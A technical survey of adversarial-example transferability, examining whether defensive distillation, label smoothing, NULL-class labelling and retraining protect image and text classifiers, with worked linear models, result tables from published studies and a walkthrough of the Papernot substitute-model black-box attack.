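A simple model shows how much an attacker has to change a picture. It assumes two networks, each with two classes and a logit gap that changes linearly around the picture. Both gaps equal m at the original picture and have gradients of length ‖w‖, but the gradients point in different directions. The gradient alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between them.

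The attacker moves the picture directly against the source's gradient until the source's logit gap is −κ, where κ is the attack confidence. This takes a distance of

d = (m + κ) / ‖w‖

Only a fraction c of that movement runs against the target's gradient, so the target's logit gap becomes

m − c(m + κ)

The target's decision flips once this falls below zero, so κ has to be at least

m(1/c − 1)

The table shows the result for a gap of m = 10. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

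| Alignment c | κ needed to reach the target's boundary | Distance moved, relative to the source's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 time |
| 1/2 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1/3 | 20 | 3 times |
| 1/5 | 40 | 5 times |

At c = 1/2, an attack that stops on the source's boundary leaves the target with a gap of 5, so the example fails even though the target has no defence. The attacker can fix this by doubling the perturbation, if the larger change is still acceptable.

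Multiplying the target's logits by a positive number s multiplies both its starting gap and its gradient by s. After the attack, its gap is s(m − c(m + κ)), which has the same sign as it would without the scaling. The enlarged logits of a distilled network therefore don't protect it from transferred examples.

If the gaps and gradients differ in size, the condition for transfer is

D_s + κ/‖w_s‖ ≥ D_t / c

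where D_s and D_t are the distances from the picture to the source's and the target's boundaries, and w_s is the source's gradient. A defence can lower the transfer rate only by increasing D_t or reducing c. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had to go 82% further on their distilled CIFAR-10 network than on the undistilled one. If the boundary really was that much further away, the κ needed at c = 1/2 would rise from 10 to about 26.

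The scale of the source's logits matters because κ is measured in logit units. For a source with a gap of 10, setting κ = 20 triples the distance moved. Multiplying that source's logits by 100 raises the gap to 1,000, so κ = 20 adds only 2% to the distance. The same κ can therefore produce a strong attack on an ordinary source and a barely successful one on a distilled source.

The condition also explains why examples can transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the alignment c is the same both ways. Suppose a picture is 1 unit from network A's boundary and 3 units from network B's, and c = 1/2. An example that just reaches B's boundary moves 1.5 units against A's gradient, which is enough to fool A. An example that just reaches A's boundary moves only 0.5 units against B's gradient, but it would need to move 3 units to fool B.

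Real networks aren't linear, and an iterative attack changes direction as it goes, so the alignment at the original picture may be weak evidence about the boundary several steps away.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, apply a similar linear approximation to the loss. They define the transferability of an example as the target's loss on it. For an L2 change of size ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

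ε · c · ‖∇L_t‖

where ∇L_t is the target's input gradient and c is the alignment of the two loss gradients. A white-box attacker has c = 1, so c is the share of the white-box increase that a transfer attacker can achieve.

From this they identify two influences on transfer, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment, and they add a third, the variability of the source's loss. If the loss surface changes a lot when the attacker trains the source on a different sample of the same kind of data, the attack is likely to find a peak that exists only on that source.

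To test these ideas, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the targets and 5,900 different ones for the sources. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks. When the source and target were better aligned, their adversarial changes were more similar, and the target's error under transfer was closer to its error under a white-box attack. More strongly regularised models, which have smoother loss surfaces, were better sources on average. An experiment on Android malware gave largely the same results.

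Demontis and colleagues recommend that defenders shrink the input gradient, for example through stronger regularisation. This advice needs care with soft labels, because enlarging a network's logits can shrink its cross-entropy gradient to zero, and the formula then wrongly predicts no transfer. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms, but their warning does not cover this case, because a network and its scaled copy come from the same algorithm.

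Their experiments used a loss based directly on the classifier's score, so saturation didn't affect them. They also note that attacking a smoother source can work better than attacking the target directly, because it can avoid the target's obscured gradients. A defended model that resists white-box attacks by masking its gradients may therefore be easier to fool with examples made on the undefended original.

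### Stopping at the boundary and starting from new weights

Katzir and Elovici measured the effect of changing only a network's random initial weights. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST as the source and 100 more as targets, all with the same architecture, training images and algorithm. They then made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 test images with a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the decision boundary and so produces examples very close to it.

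On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets and made 2% of them predict the same wrong class as the source. A repeat on CIFAR-10 with larger networks and 100 test images gave 36% and 23%. None of these targets had a defence, so if someone had presented one of the MNIST targets as a defended model and tested it on these examples without a control, it would have wrongly seemed to resist about 92% of them because of a defence.

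These figures are low partly because of the new start and partly because the attack stopped almost as soon as it fooled the source, which corresponds to κ = 0 in the linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues found far more transfer with larger FGSM steps between MNIST networks that also differed only in their random start. Demontis and colleagues likewise recommend attacks that maximise confidence within a distance limit over attacks that look for the smallest change.

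Whether an adversarial example transferred depended much more on the original picture than on the adversarial change made to it. On MNIST, the share of target models fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same picture and 0.18 among all examples. One would expect this if some pictures lie close to the decision boundary in nearly every network. A transfer test on a small set of pictures could therefore overestimate or underestimate the transfer rate.

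Katzir and Elovici also compared two CIFAR-10 source models that differed only in their initial weights. They attacked the same pictures with the same settings on both models and checked whether the two examples made from each picture had the same result on each target. The results agreed 80% of the time, but many of the agreements came from examples that failed on every target. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%.

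One explanation is that most of the space of possible images contains little or no training data. Training images fix the decision boundary in some places, but elsewhere training barely changes the network, and the boundary depends largely on the initial weights. Adversarial examples often lie in these poorly covered regions. Two networks with different initial weights can therefore agree on almost every ordinary picture but disagree on pictures altered by an attacker.

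Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer isn't much of a threat to real systems, because an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will work. This may be true for an attacker who has only one attempt and must succeed. But the experiments in their paper used examples that barely fool the source model, which are the least likely to transfer. An attacker who can make larger changes or try several times has a much better chance of succeeding.

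### Different training data

Training the target on different images can move its decision boundary further. Szegedy and colleagues trained models on separate halves of MNIST. The smallest changes that fooled a model trained on one half rarely fooled a model trained on the other, but larger changes did so much more often.

Training on separate data is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can push examples well past the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues always trained their source and target models on separate images, and attacks still transferred. When they cut the source model's training set to a fifth of its size, the target models' error rates under attack stayed about the same.

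Different training images usually don't explain the failure under defensive distillation or label smoothing, because both methods reuse the original images. If the defender also collected new data, a lower transfer rate could come from that data rather than the defence, so the control network would need to be trained on the same new images with ordinary labels.

### What soft labels ask of the boundary

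Neither kind of soft label calls for a different boundary where there is plenty of data. Suppose that pictures like x belong to class k with probability P_k. For a sufficiently flexible network, the smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted probability of class k is

(1 − α)P_k + α/K

Smoothing brings these probabilities closer together but keeps their order, as long as α is below 1. For example, suppose a badly written digit is a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. At α = 0.5, the best predictions are 0.35 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and 0.05 for each of the other digits, so "7" still has the highest probability.

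A distilled network is trained to match its teacher's probabilities, so it should also classify inputs the same way. But the teacher is trained from its own random initial weights, so its decision boundary can differ from the original model's.

These arguments hold only where the training data determines the network's outputs. Soft labels could still change what the network does on altered pictures, for instance by reducing overfitting, but this has to be tested by experiment.

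### When the source is smoothed

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied how the source network's training affects transfer. Mild adversarial training makes a network a better source but strong adversarial training makes it a worse one, which they explain by a trade-off between two properties.

One property that affects transfer is the smoothness of the source model's loss surface, meaning how slowly the input gradient changes as the picture changes. (This is different from label smoothing, though one can affect the other.) On a smooth surface, the direction that the attacker computes at the original picture remains useful further away. The other property is gradient similarity, the alignment c of the two models' loss gradients. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the source model's adversarial training, the smoothness of its loss surface rose quickly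 and then levelled off, while its gradient similarity to ordinary target models kept falling.

Across sources trained in different ways, both properties correlated with the success of the attack. For a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, raising the L∞ limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation with similarity from 0.92 to 0.82 and raised the correlation with smoothness from 0.61 to 0.77. This makes sense, because the initial direction matters most for a short attack, while a longer one depends more on the gradient staying stable.

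Label smoothing made the source model's loss surface smoother but its gradients much less similar to those of ordinary target models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on altered data reduces this similarity, and that altering the labels reduces it more than altering the images does.

Overall, label smoothing made networks much worse sources of transferred adversarial examples. With PGD at 8/255, examples from ordinary ResNet18 networks fooled ordinary VGG16 targets 71.4% of the time. Examples from smoothed ResNet18 networks fooled them 44.8% of the time when smoothing moved 0.1 of the label weight to the wrong classes (α ≈ 0.11), and 46.8% when it moved 0.5 (α ≈ 0.56). The results were similar on other targets and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

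Some of this weakness probably comes from PGD working poorly on smoothed networks rather than from a difference in boundaries. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, the lightly smoothed source reached 49.7% on VGG16 and the ordinary source dropped to 54.5%. The difference shrank from 27 points to 5, though the error bars on the two percentages are about 11 and 7 points. The ordinary source may have dropped because AutoAttack can stop as soon as it fools the source, leaving little margin for transfer.

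These tests don't show that a smoothed network resists transferred examples, because the attacker crafts the examples on the smoothed network and uses them against an ordinary one. A defender who deploys a smoothed network needs it to resist examples crafted on an ordinary network.

### When the target is smoothed

Zhang and colleagues also tested targets trained with altered data or labels. The table shows those results alongside the results for ordinary targets. All sources are ResNet18 networks and all targets are VGG16 networks, trained on CIFAR-10.

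| Source | Target | Gradient alignment | Examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Smoothed | Ordinary | 0.047 | 44.8% to 46.8% |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 0.014 | 72.3% |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 0.022 | 46.7% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.131 | 51.3% (milder training), 22.5% (stronger) |

The figures for ordinary targets are for a limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't state the limit for the other targets, but it was probably the same. Their best source, for example, fooled the smoothed target 96.9% of the time, which is close to its rate against ordinary VGG16 targets at 8/255 (96.6%) and well above its rate against them at 4/255 (70.1%).

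With the same limit, smoothing the target made no visible difference to how often attacks succeeded, whether the source was smoothed or ordinary. But smoothing the source lowered the success rate by about 25 points for both kinds of target.

The alignment figures would have suggested a quite different result. An ordinary source's alignment with the smoothed target was a tenth of its alignment with the ordinary target, so the linear model predicts that the attacker would have to move ten times as far. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that alignment compares gradients of the cross-entropy loss, and smoothing turns these towards an average of the rival classes. Smoothing can therefore change the gradient at the original picture while barely moving the decision boundary. The misdirected gradients that make a smoothed network look robust to PGD would also make it look poorly aligned with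 other networks.

Adversarial training, by contrast, hardly changed the alignment, but far fewer examples transferred. In the linear model, this means c stayed about the same and D_t increased, as one would expect from a defence that moves the boundary away from the pictures. This comparison is less exact, because the strength of the adversarial training used for the alignment figure isn't clear.

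Zhang and colleagues' test is limited evidence about label smoothing as a defence. The source and target had different architectures, so their boundaries would have differed even without smoothing. Smoothing might make more difference for a retrained copy of the original model, which has the same architecture. The perturbation limit of 8/255 also lets the attack go well past the source's boundary, which could hide the effect of a small shift in the target's boundary. They didn't test defensive distillation, whose soft labels vary from picture to picture.

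### Better sources

The attacker can retrain the original model before using it to make examples. Zhang and colleagues' best source model was trained with a penalty on the gradients of the logits and a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Switching to it raised the success rate on the smoothed target from 72.3% to 96.9%.

*LRS* (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023) improved an existing source model in a similar way, training it for ten more passes through the data with penalties on the size of its input gradient and on how quickly that gradient changes. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, the average success rate against five other networks rose from 64.9% to 95.5%. The targets did not change, so all of the improvement came from the source. Examples from a better source may therefore still fool a defended model that resists examples from an ordinary one.

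Adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained network transfer well to another. On Zhang and colleagues' more strongly trained target, switching from an ordinary source network to one with the same training as the target raised the success rate from 22.5% to 69.6%. On the smoothed target, switching from an ordinary source to a smoothed one lowered it from 72.3% to 46.7%. Adversarially trained networks seem to share weaknesses that ordinary networks don't have. There is no sign of this among smoothed networks, which is another reason to doubt that smoothing moves the boundary in a consistent way.

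Newer experiments support this account of adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, across 36 architectures, adversarially trained models produce examples that transfer significantly better than those from ordinary models. It allows changes of up to 16 brightness levels, a generous limit that favours sources with smooth loss surfaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar parts of the input, even when their architectures differ, while the sensitivities are almost unrelated in pairs that include an ordinary classifier. Examples also transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers than in pairs that included an ordinary one. Within the adversarially trained group, plain PGD did about as well as an attack designed to transfer.

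How well a source model works also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared network backbone mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a version of Carlini and Wagner's. The study doesn't measure gradients, so it can't show whether their alignment explains the difference. It also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect an incompatible source and target rather than a robust target.

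The finding on pretraining suggests that more of the old examples would probably still work if the defender fine-tuned the original model on soft labels instead of starting from new random weights, because the two models would share most of their training history. A fair control would be the original model after the same amount of further training on ordinary labels.

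## How often do transferred examples fool distilled and smoothed models?

On MNIST, an attacker who pushes adversarial examples far enough past an ordinary network's decision boundary can fool a distilled network every time. Carlini and Wagner showed this in the study where they also broke distillation directly. They argued that a robust defence has to stop transfer, because an attacker could otherwise craft examples on a network that is easy to attack and use them against the defended one.

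### Raising the attack confidence

Carlini and Wagner measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They crafted examples on one network using their L2 attack, with the attack confidence κ ranging from 0 to 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ was about 20, then levelled off near 100%. They then repeated the experiment with a target distilled at T = 100. The examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

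The ordinary pair is a good control because the ordinary target also had its own random start and its own half of the data. At κ = 20, nearly every example fooled the ordinary target, but some still failed on the distilled one, so retraining alone doesn't explain the difference. However, Carlini and Wagner describe only one network of each kind, so a random start that happened to make the distilled target unusually resistant could account for some of it.

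In the linear model, the distance an attack moves is proportional to m + κ, where m is the source's logit gap on the original picture. Raising κ from 20 to 40 multiplies that distance by (m + 40)/(m + 20), which is below 2 for any positive m. By this rough estimate, the attacker has to go further to fool the distilled network, but less than twice as far. On MNIST, the direct L2 attack needed changes about 25% larger on the distilled network, so a slightly more distant boundary might explain part of the difference and weaker gradient alignment the rest. The comparison is loose because the 25% is an average, while the point where transfer reaches 100% depends on the pictures that are hardest to transfer.

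Carlini and Wagner don't report how much these high-confidence examples differ from the original pictures, and an attack that needs κ = 40 might have to change a picture so much that a person would notice. In other MNIST tests, Papernot and McDaniel found by inspection that changes with an L2 norm above 5 begin to alter the digit itself, by partly erasing it or making another digit show through. Carlini and Wagner's direct attack needed an average L2 norm of only 1.76 on an ordinary network with κ = 0, so a higher-confidence attack could make somewhat larger changes and still stay below 5. The experiment shows that distillation doesn't block transfer, but without the distances at κ = 20 and κ = 40, it isn't clear whether the changes stay below that threshold.

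### Building a substitute from the target's answers

Carlini and Wagner's source network had half of MNIST to learn from. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assume a much weaker attacker, who can submit inputs to the target and see only the label it predicts. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels. For MNIST, the attack works as follows:

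1. Collect about 100 images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the target's label changes with each pixel, and make a new image by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of that derivative.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the training set and train the substitute again.
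5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several rounds, then run FGSM on the substitute.

In the third step, the attacker looks for images in directions where the output changes quickly, because these help most in locating the target's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new images with random noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn. The training set doubles in each round, so the attacker needs 800 labels after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

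Transferred examples can fool undefended systems. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services and attacked each with 800 queries. With FGSM at ε = 0.3, examples from a logistic-regression substitute fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. The rate depends heavily on ε, the size of the change. For one neural-network substitute and an undefended target, the rate rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Papernot and colleagues advise against raising ε above 0.4 because larger changes are easier to see and add little to the transfer rate.

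They then attacked MNIST networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed directly on these networks failed, but those computed on a substitute succeeded at every temperature. They plot the success rates as curves but don't state the numbers.

Distillation doesn't stop the substitute attack because enlarging the logits doesn't change the labels the substitute learns from. The substitute trains without a raised temperature, so its softmax doesn't saturate and FGSM can use its gradients. Papernot and colleagues similarly attribute distillation's apparent robustness to small gradients near the training images.

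Attacking with examples made on a substitute trained on the target's labels is a harder test of a defence than using examples made on the original model. If distillation moves the decision boundary, the substitute learns to approximate the new boundary from those labels. Keeping the original model secret therefore gives little protection if outsiders can query the distilled one.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether examples made on the original model transfer less often after distillation. Papernot and colleagues also don't describe the same attack on a network retrained without distillation, so distillation may still have lowered the transfer rate somewhat.

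They did run the attack on adversarially trained networks, which makes a useful comparison. These networks were trained on FGSM examples with ε set to 0.15 or 0.3. The table shows how often FGSM examples fooled them, depending on where the attacker crafted the examples.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Crafted on the target itself | Crafted on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
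| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The networks trained at ε = 0.15 show the same pattern as the distilled ones. Examples made on the substitute fooled them far more often than examples made on the networks themselves, which is a sign of masked gradients. Training at ε = 0.3 nearly stopped both attacks at the same ε, and when the attacks used ε = 0.4, the direct one worked better, as usual. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a defence has to withstand changes of a realistic size, and that resisting tiny changes only masks the gradient. The low success rates at ε = 0.3 may reflect overfitting, because they come from the same one-step attack that the network trained on.

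Papernot and colleagues also compared the signs of the substitute's and the target's gradients on the MNIST test images. On undefended networks, the signs agreed far more often than they would by chance, and the researchers offer this as an explanation for transfer. The same comparison would be misleading on a distilled target, because examples still transfer where the target's gradients have rounded to zero and have no sign to compare.

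### Adding a class for suspicious inputs

Soft labels on the existing classes hadn't stopped transfer, so Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a class called NULL for invalid inputs. During training, they generated adversarial examples and assigned NULL a probability that rose with the size of the change. These labels are also soft, but the probability taken from the correct class goes to NULL instead of to the other real classes, so the network can reject the input.

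In Hosseini and colleagues' attacks, the attacker trains a substitute on 100 labelled MNIST images, validates it on another 50, and never queries the target. The attacker then changes a limited share of the pixels to reach a chosen wrong class. These examples transferred to an undefended neural network 66% of the time with 10% of the maximum possible change, and 78% of the time with 20%. Hosseini and colleagues report that NULL labelling resists such examples while maintaining accuracy on ordinary images. But the method trains on adversarial examples, so its success wouldn't show that soft labels alone are enough.

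Papernot and McDaniel used the extra class without generating adversarial examples. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, they set out to fix the two ways in which attackers had beaten the original method, which were transfer from an undefended network and Carlini and Wagner's direct attack. The first network now trains at T = 1. They run it 20 times on each training image while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and measure how much the logits vary between runs. If the variance for an image is σ and the largest variance in the training set is σ_max, the new label is

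correct class: 1 − 0.9 σ/σ_max

outlier class: 0.9 σ/σ_max

Every class except the correct class and the outlier class gets zero. For example, an image with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 on its correct class and 0.45 on the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum variance, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the second network learns to reject the image. The finished network wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of legitimate test images, so few images can have variance that high.

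The second network also trains at T = 1, so no change of temperature inflates its logits. Papernot and McDaniel add a term based on the logit gap to its training loss, to make small changes less effective. (As printed, this term is a constant unless a wrong class leads the correct one by more than 40 logits, and then it rewards the mistake, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

The new network was 97.28% accurate on unaltered MNIST images, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. The defence succeeds on an altered image if the network labels it correctly or rejects it. It succeeded on a large share of the FGSM-type and saliency examples when the L2 norm of the change was below 4. It did less well against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which could still evade it with κ between 2 and 2.5.

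To test transfer, Papernot and McDaniel gave the attacker source networks with the same architecture and training data as the target, either undefended or trained with the new defence. They plot the results as curves and report that misclassification was comparable to that under white-box attack with both kinds of source. Transferred examples were somewhat more likely to be put in the outlier class.

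They take this as a sign that the defence doesn't mask its gradients. If it did, examples transferred from an undefended network would probably have fooled it more often than a direct attack, as they did with the original distillation. But a white-box attacker should normally do clearly better than one working from another network. When the two do equally well, the direct attack may not be exploiting its access to the target.

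The test also provides little evidence about very confident examples. For the attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, Papernot and McDaniel discuss values of κ around 2, whereas transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks approached 100% only at about 20. They point out that examples made with κ of about 2 transfer less well between different architectures, and that their results are therefore pessimistic because the attacker had the target's exact architecture. Examples with a much higher κ might transfer more often, or they might be so unusual that the model assigns them to the outlier class.

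Papernot and McDaniel report error rates of 90.8% to 96.0% for the undefended network, but these are for white-box attacks. They don't describe testing the transferred examples on a network retrained without the defence, so retraining alone may account for some of the failures to transfer. The rejections are easier to attribute to the defence, because an ordinary network has no outlier class.

### Distilled text classifiers

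Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) included the missing control in a study of text, *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained small convolutional networks on two tasks, sorting news articles from the AG corpus into four topics and deciding whether an Amazon film review was positive or negative.

Soll and colleagues attacked text by editing one word at a time, because a word can't be changed by a small amount in the way that FGSM changes a pixel. They used the gradient to rank the words by importance and edited the most important first. The attack deletes adverbs, and it replaces other words or adds a word in front of them, choosing from synonyms, common typing errors and words that appear in only one class. In one example, inserting the name "Yukos" into a report on Olympic basketball changed the predicted topic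 from sport to world news. On the undistilled networks, the attack needed a median of two edits for the news articles and three for the reviews.

One experiment tested examples crafted on an undistilled network against networks distilled at four temperatures, then against networks retrained without distillation.

| Target | Transfer rate, AG news | Transfer rate, Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly retrained | 36.9% | 25.0% |
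| Distilled at T = 10 | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 33.1% | 19.9% |
| Distilled at T = 30 | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| Distilled at T = 40 | 33.7% | 21.1% |

On the news task, about 94% of the apparent protection from distillation at T = 20 comes from using a different network. Plain retraining (first row) stops 63.1% of the examples and distillation stops 66.9%, so distillation itself accounts for at most 3.8 points. On the reviews, distillation lowered the transfer rate by three to five points at three temperatures and made no difference at the fourth. Soll and colleagues conclude that distillation has only a small effect on transfer and doesn't prevent it.

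Even these small differences may overstate the benefit. Soll and colleagues tested an example only if the distilled network had classified the unaltered text correctly. On the reviews, distillation lowered accuracy from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%. The texts that a less accurate network still classifies correctly are probably easier and further from its decision boundary, so fewer of their altered versions would fool it. The four news results are consistent, but all use the same control figure, so an unusually vulnerable control would make all four look better.

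The distillation they describe also differs from the original defence. They trained the first network as usual and raised the temperature only to calculate its soft labels, as Hinton and colleagues did when compressing models. This shouldn't enlarge the logits the way training the first network at a high temperature does.

It may also explain why distillation gave so little protection against direct attack, which succeeded on 96% to 98% of texts. Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking doesn't stop their attack because it uses the gradient only to rank words. But if the gradients had rounded to zero, the attack couldn't have ranked the words, so these networks probably weren't saturated. The transfer result therefore shows that retraining on a teacher's soft labels does very little to stop transferred examples when the logits stay close to their ordinary size.

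### Smoothed networks

Much of the evidence for label smoothing comes from attacks computed on the smoothed network itself. Goibert and Dohmatob, for instance, say they focus on white-box attacks. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) includes black-box attacks, but these repeatedly query the smoothed model until it makes a mistake and don't reuse examples made on another model.

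Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with and without label smoothing (α = 0.45) and attacked each version separately. The table shows the attack success rates on two of their tasks, sorting AG news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews are positive.

| Attack | AG news, ordinary | AG news, smoothed | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
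| TextFooler (black-box) | 88.26% | 77.47% | 96.38% | 88.92% |
| BAE (black-box) | 74.83% | 62.82% | 57.11% | 53.42% |
| SemAttack (white-box) | 52.65% | 30.49% | 86.41% | 54.05% |

Smoothing helped most against the white-box attack, as expected if it misdirects the gradient. The black-box attacks don't use gradients, so the smaller gains against them must have another cause. Smoothing may have changed the decision boundary, or the attacks' search may work less well on smoothed outputs. One could test whether smoothing stops transfer by running the texts that fooled the ordinary BERT on the smoothed version and on a second ordinary one. Many would probably fool both, because all three models would start from the same pretrained weights.

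Fu and colleagues tested transfer to their CIFAR-10 network smoothed at α = 0.9, using examples crafted on an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. For comparison, they used the same source network to attack two adversarially trained networks, one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method and one by a variant called TRADES. The table shows each target's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

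| Attack | Smoothed, examples made on itself | Smoothed, transferred examples | Adversarially trained, transferred examples | TRADES, transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 50.31% | 84.75% | 86.11% |
| PGD | 74.83% (20 steps) | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 8.49% or 37.83%, depending on the starting point | 9.23% | 85.19% | 87.90% |

Fu and colleagues don't restate the perturbation limits for the transfer test, but they presumably kept those from their direct attacks, 8/255 in L∞ and 140/255 in L2.

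The effect of smoothing is clearest under PGD. The smoothed network classified about three-quarters of the pictures correctly when the attacker used the smoothed network's gradients, but only 8.15% when the attacker used an ordinary network's gradients. Nearly all of these pictures therefore had adversarial examples close by, which the attacker could find easily with the ordinary network's gradients but usually missed with the smoothed network's. Fu and colleagues similarly conclude that smoothing changes the direction of the gradient and so misdirects the direct attack.

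Since the smoothed network was 94.74% accurate on unaltered pictures, the transferred PGD examples turned about 91% of its correct answers into wrong ones. This is close to a true transfer rate, because PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same kind to zero. The FGSM figure is harder to interpret because it covers every test picture, including any on which FGSM failed to fool the source network, and Fu and colleagues don't report how often that happened. The smoothed network may have classified some of these examples correctly only because they were weak.

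They did not retrain a network without label smoothing as a control. This hardly matters for PGD, because even if such a network had misclassified every picture, the smoothed network's advantage would be only 8.15 points. For FGSM the advantage could be as large as 50 points, so a control is essential. The true difference is probably small, since Zhang and colleagues found that transferred PGD examples fooled smoothed and ordinary targets about equally often. Their rates, around 72%, are lower than the 91% here, probably because their source and target networks had different architectures.

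The two adversarially trained networks lost very little accuracy. The one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method was 86.83% accurate on unaltered pictures and about 85% accurate under all three attacks. The TRADES network's accuracy on transferred examples is higher than the 84.92% that Fu and colleagues report for unaltered pictures, and they don't explain why. They may have tested transfer on easier pictures or used a different copy of the network, so differences of a few points in these columns aren't reliable. The gap between 8% and 85% is far too large to be explained in either of these ways.

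Training on noisy images as well as smoothed labels may make transfer harder. Shafahi and colleagues reported over 73% accuracy under transfer for this combination, far above the 8.15% for smoothing alone, although the networks and attacks differed. The noise could explain most of the improvement. Testing the same examples on a network trained with noise and ordinary labels would show how much smoothing adds.

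## What protection does retraining give a deployed model today?

Suppose someone steals the weights of a company's image classifier, and the company trains and deploys a replacement whose weights it keeps private. A company that retrained a published model is in much the same position, because anyone can download the original. In both cases, the obvious threat is a transfer attack from the old model.

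Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied this case on four tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, face recognition and skin cancer classification. They trained every version of a model from scratch with the same architecture and task data. To make the versions differ, they added a different set of artificial images to each class for each version. They then attacked a leaked version with PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and a variant of it called EAD, aiming at a chosen wrong class. On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked version and 86.6% on its replacement.

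Shan and colleagues' retraining stopped only about one attack in nine. Their artificial images should push the model versions apart, so ordinary retraining, for which they report no results, would probably have stopped even fewer. They also didn't try soft labels. In Soll and colleagues' text experiments, distillation lowered the transfer rate by at most about five percentage points more than plain retraining did, and a gain of that size would make little difference here.

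### What the attacker can still do

Retraining from a new random start mainly protects against examples that barely cross the old model's boundary, and an attacker can remove that protection by crafting stronger ones. More than 97% of Shan and colleagues' PGD examples reached a probability of 100% on the leaked model. Their examples from two weaker attacks, SPSA and DeepFool, fooled the replacement less than 12% of the time on three of the four tasks and 37% of the time on CIFAR-10. Testing a replacement only with DeepFool would therefore badly underestimate the danger.

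The attacker can also look for a source model that suits the new model better than the old one does. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) collected 24 public models for each of three datasets and ran 11 attacks on each model, giving 264 combinations of source and attack per dataset. They judged a target by its accuracy under the most successful combination. An ordinary network with private weights classified 96.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0.0% under the best transfer attack. The ordinary networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also fell to 0.0%. None of these attacks needed a leaked copy of the target. Poor alignment with one source may protect a network from that source, but the protection can disappear when the attacker has 24 to choose from. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the attacker can find the best combination with a limited number of queries.

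If the target is adversarially trained, the attacker will probably want a robust source model too. Djilani (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks in *RobustBlack* and found that transfer success can depend significantly on how closely the source's robustness matches the target's.

Attackers use several source models at once so that their examples depend less on the peculiarities of any one model, since an example that fools all of them is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Sitawarin and colleagues tested 33 attacks that combined four public models, and the best of them left their defended network with 91.7% accuracy. The best single-source attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.6%. However, that network had trained against similar sources, so the result may not hold for an ordinary one. Shan and colleagues did find that using several leaked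 versions of the same model made an attack harder for their filter to detect.

Training a substitute on the new model's answers removes the benefit of keeping the new weights private, but how practical this is depends on the task. Shan and colleagues gave their attacker a tenth of the training data and trained substitutes on the answers of leaked versions. The substitutes were accurate for CIFAR-10 and face recognition, but adversarial examples made on the ImageNet and skin cancer substitutes transferred less than 2% of the time. These low rates offer operators only limited reassurance, because an attacker who holds the leaked weights doesn't have to train a substitute from scratch.

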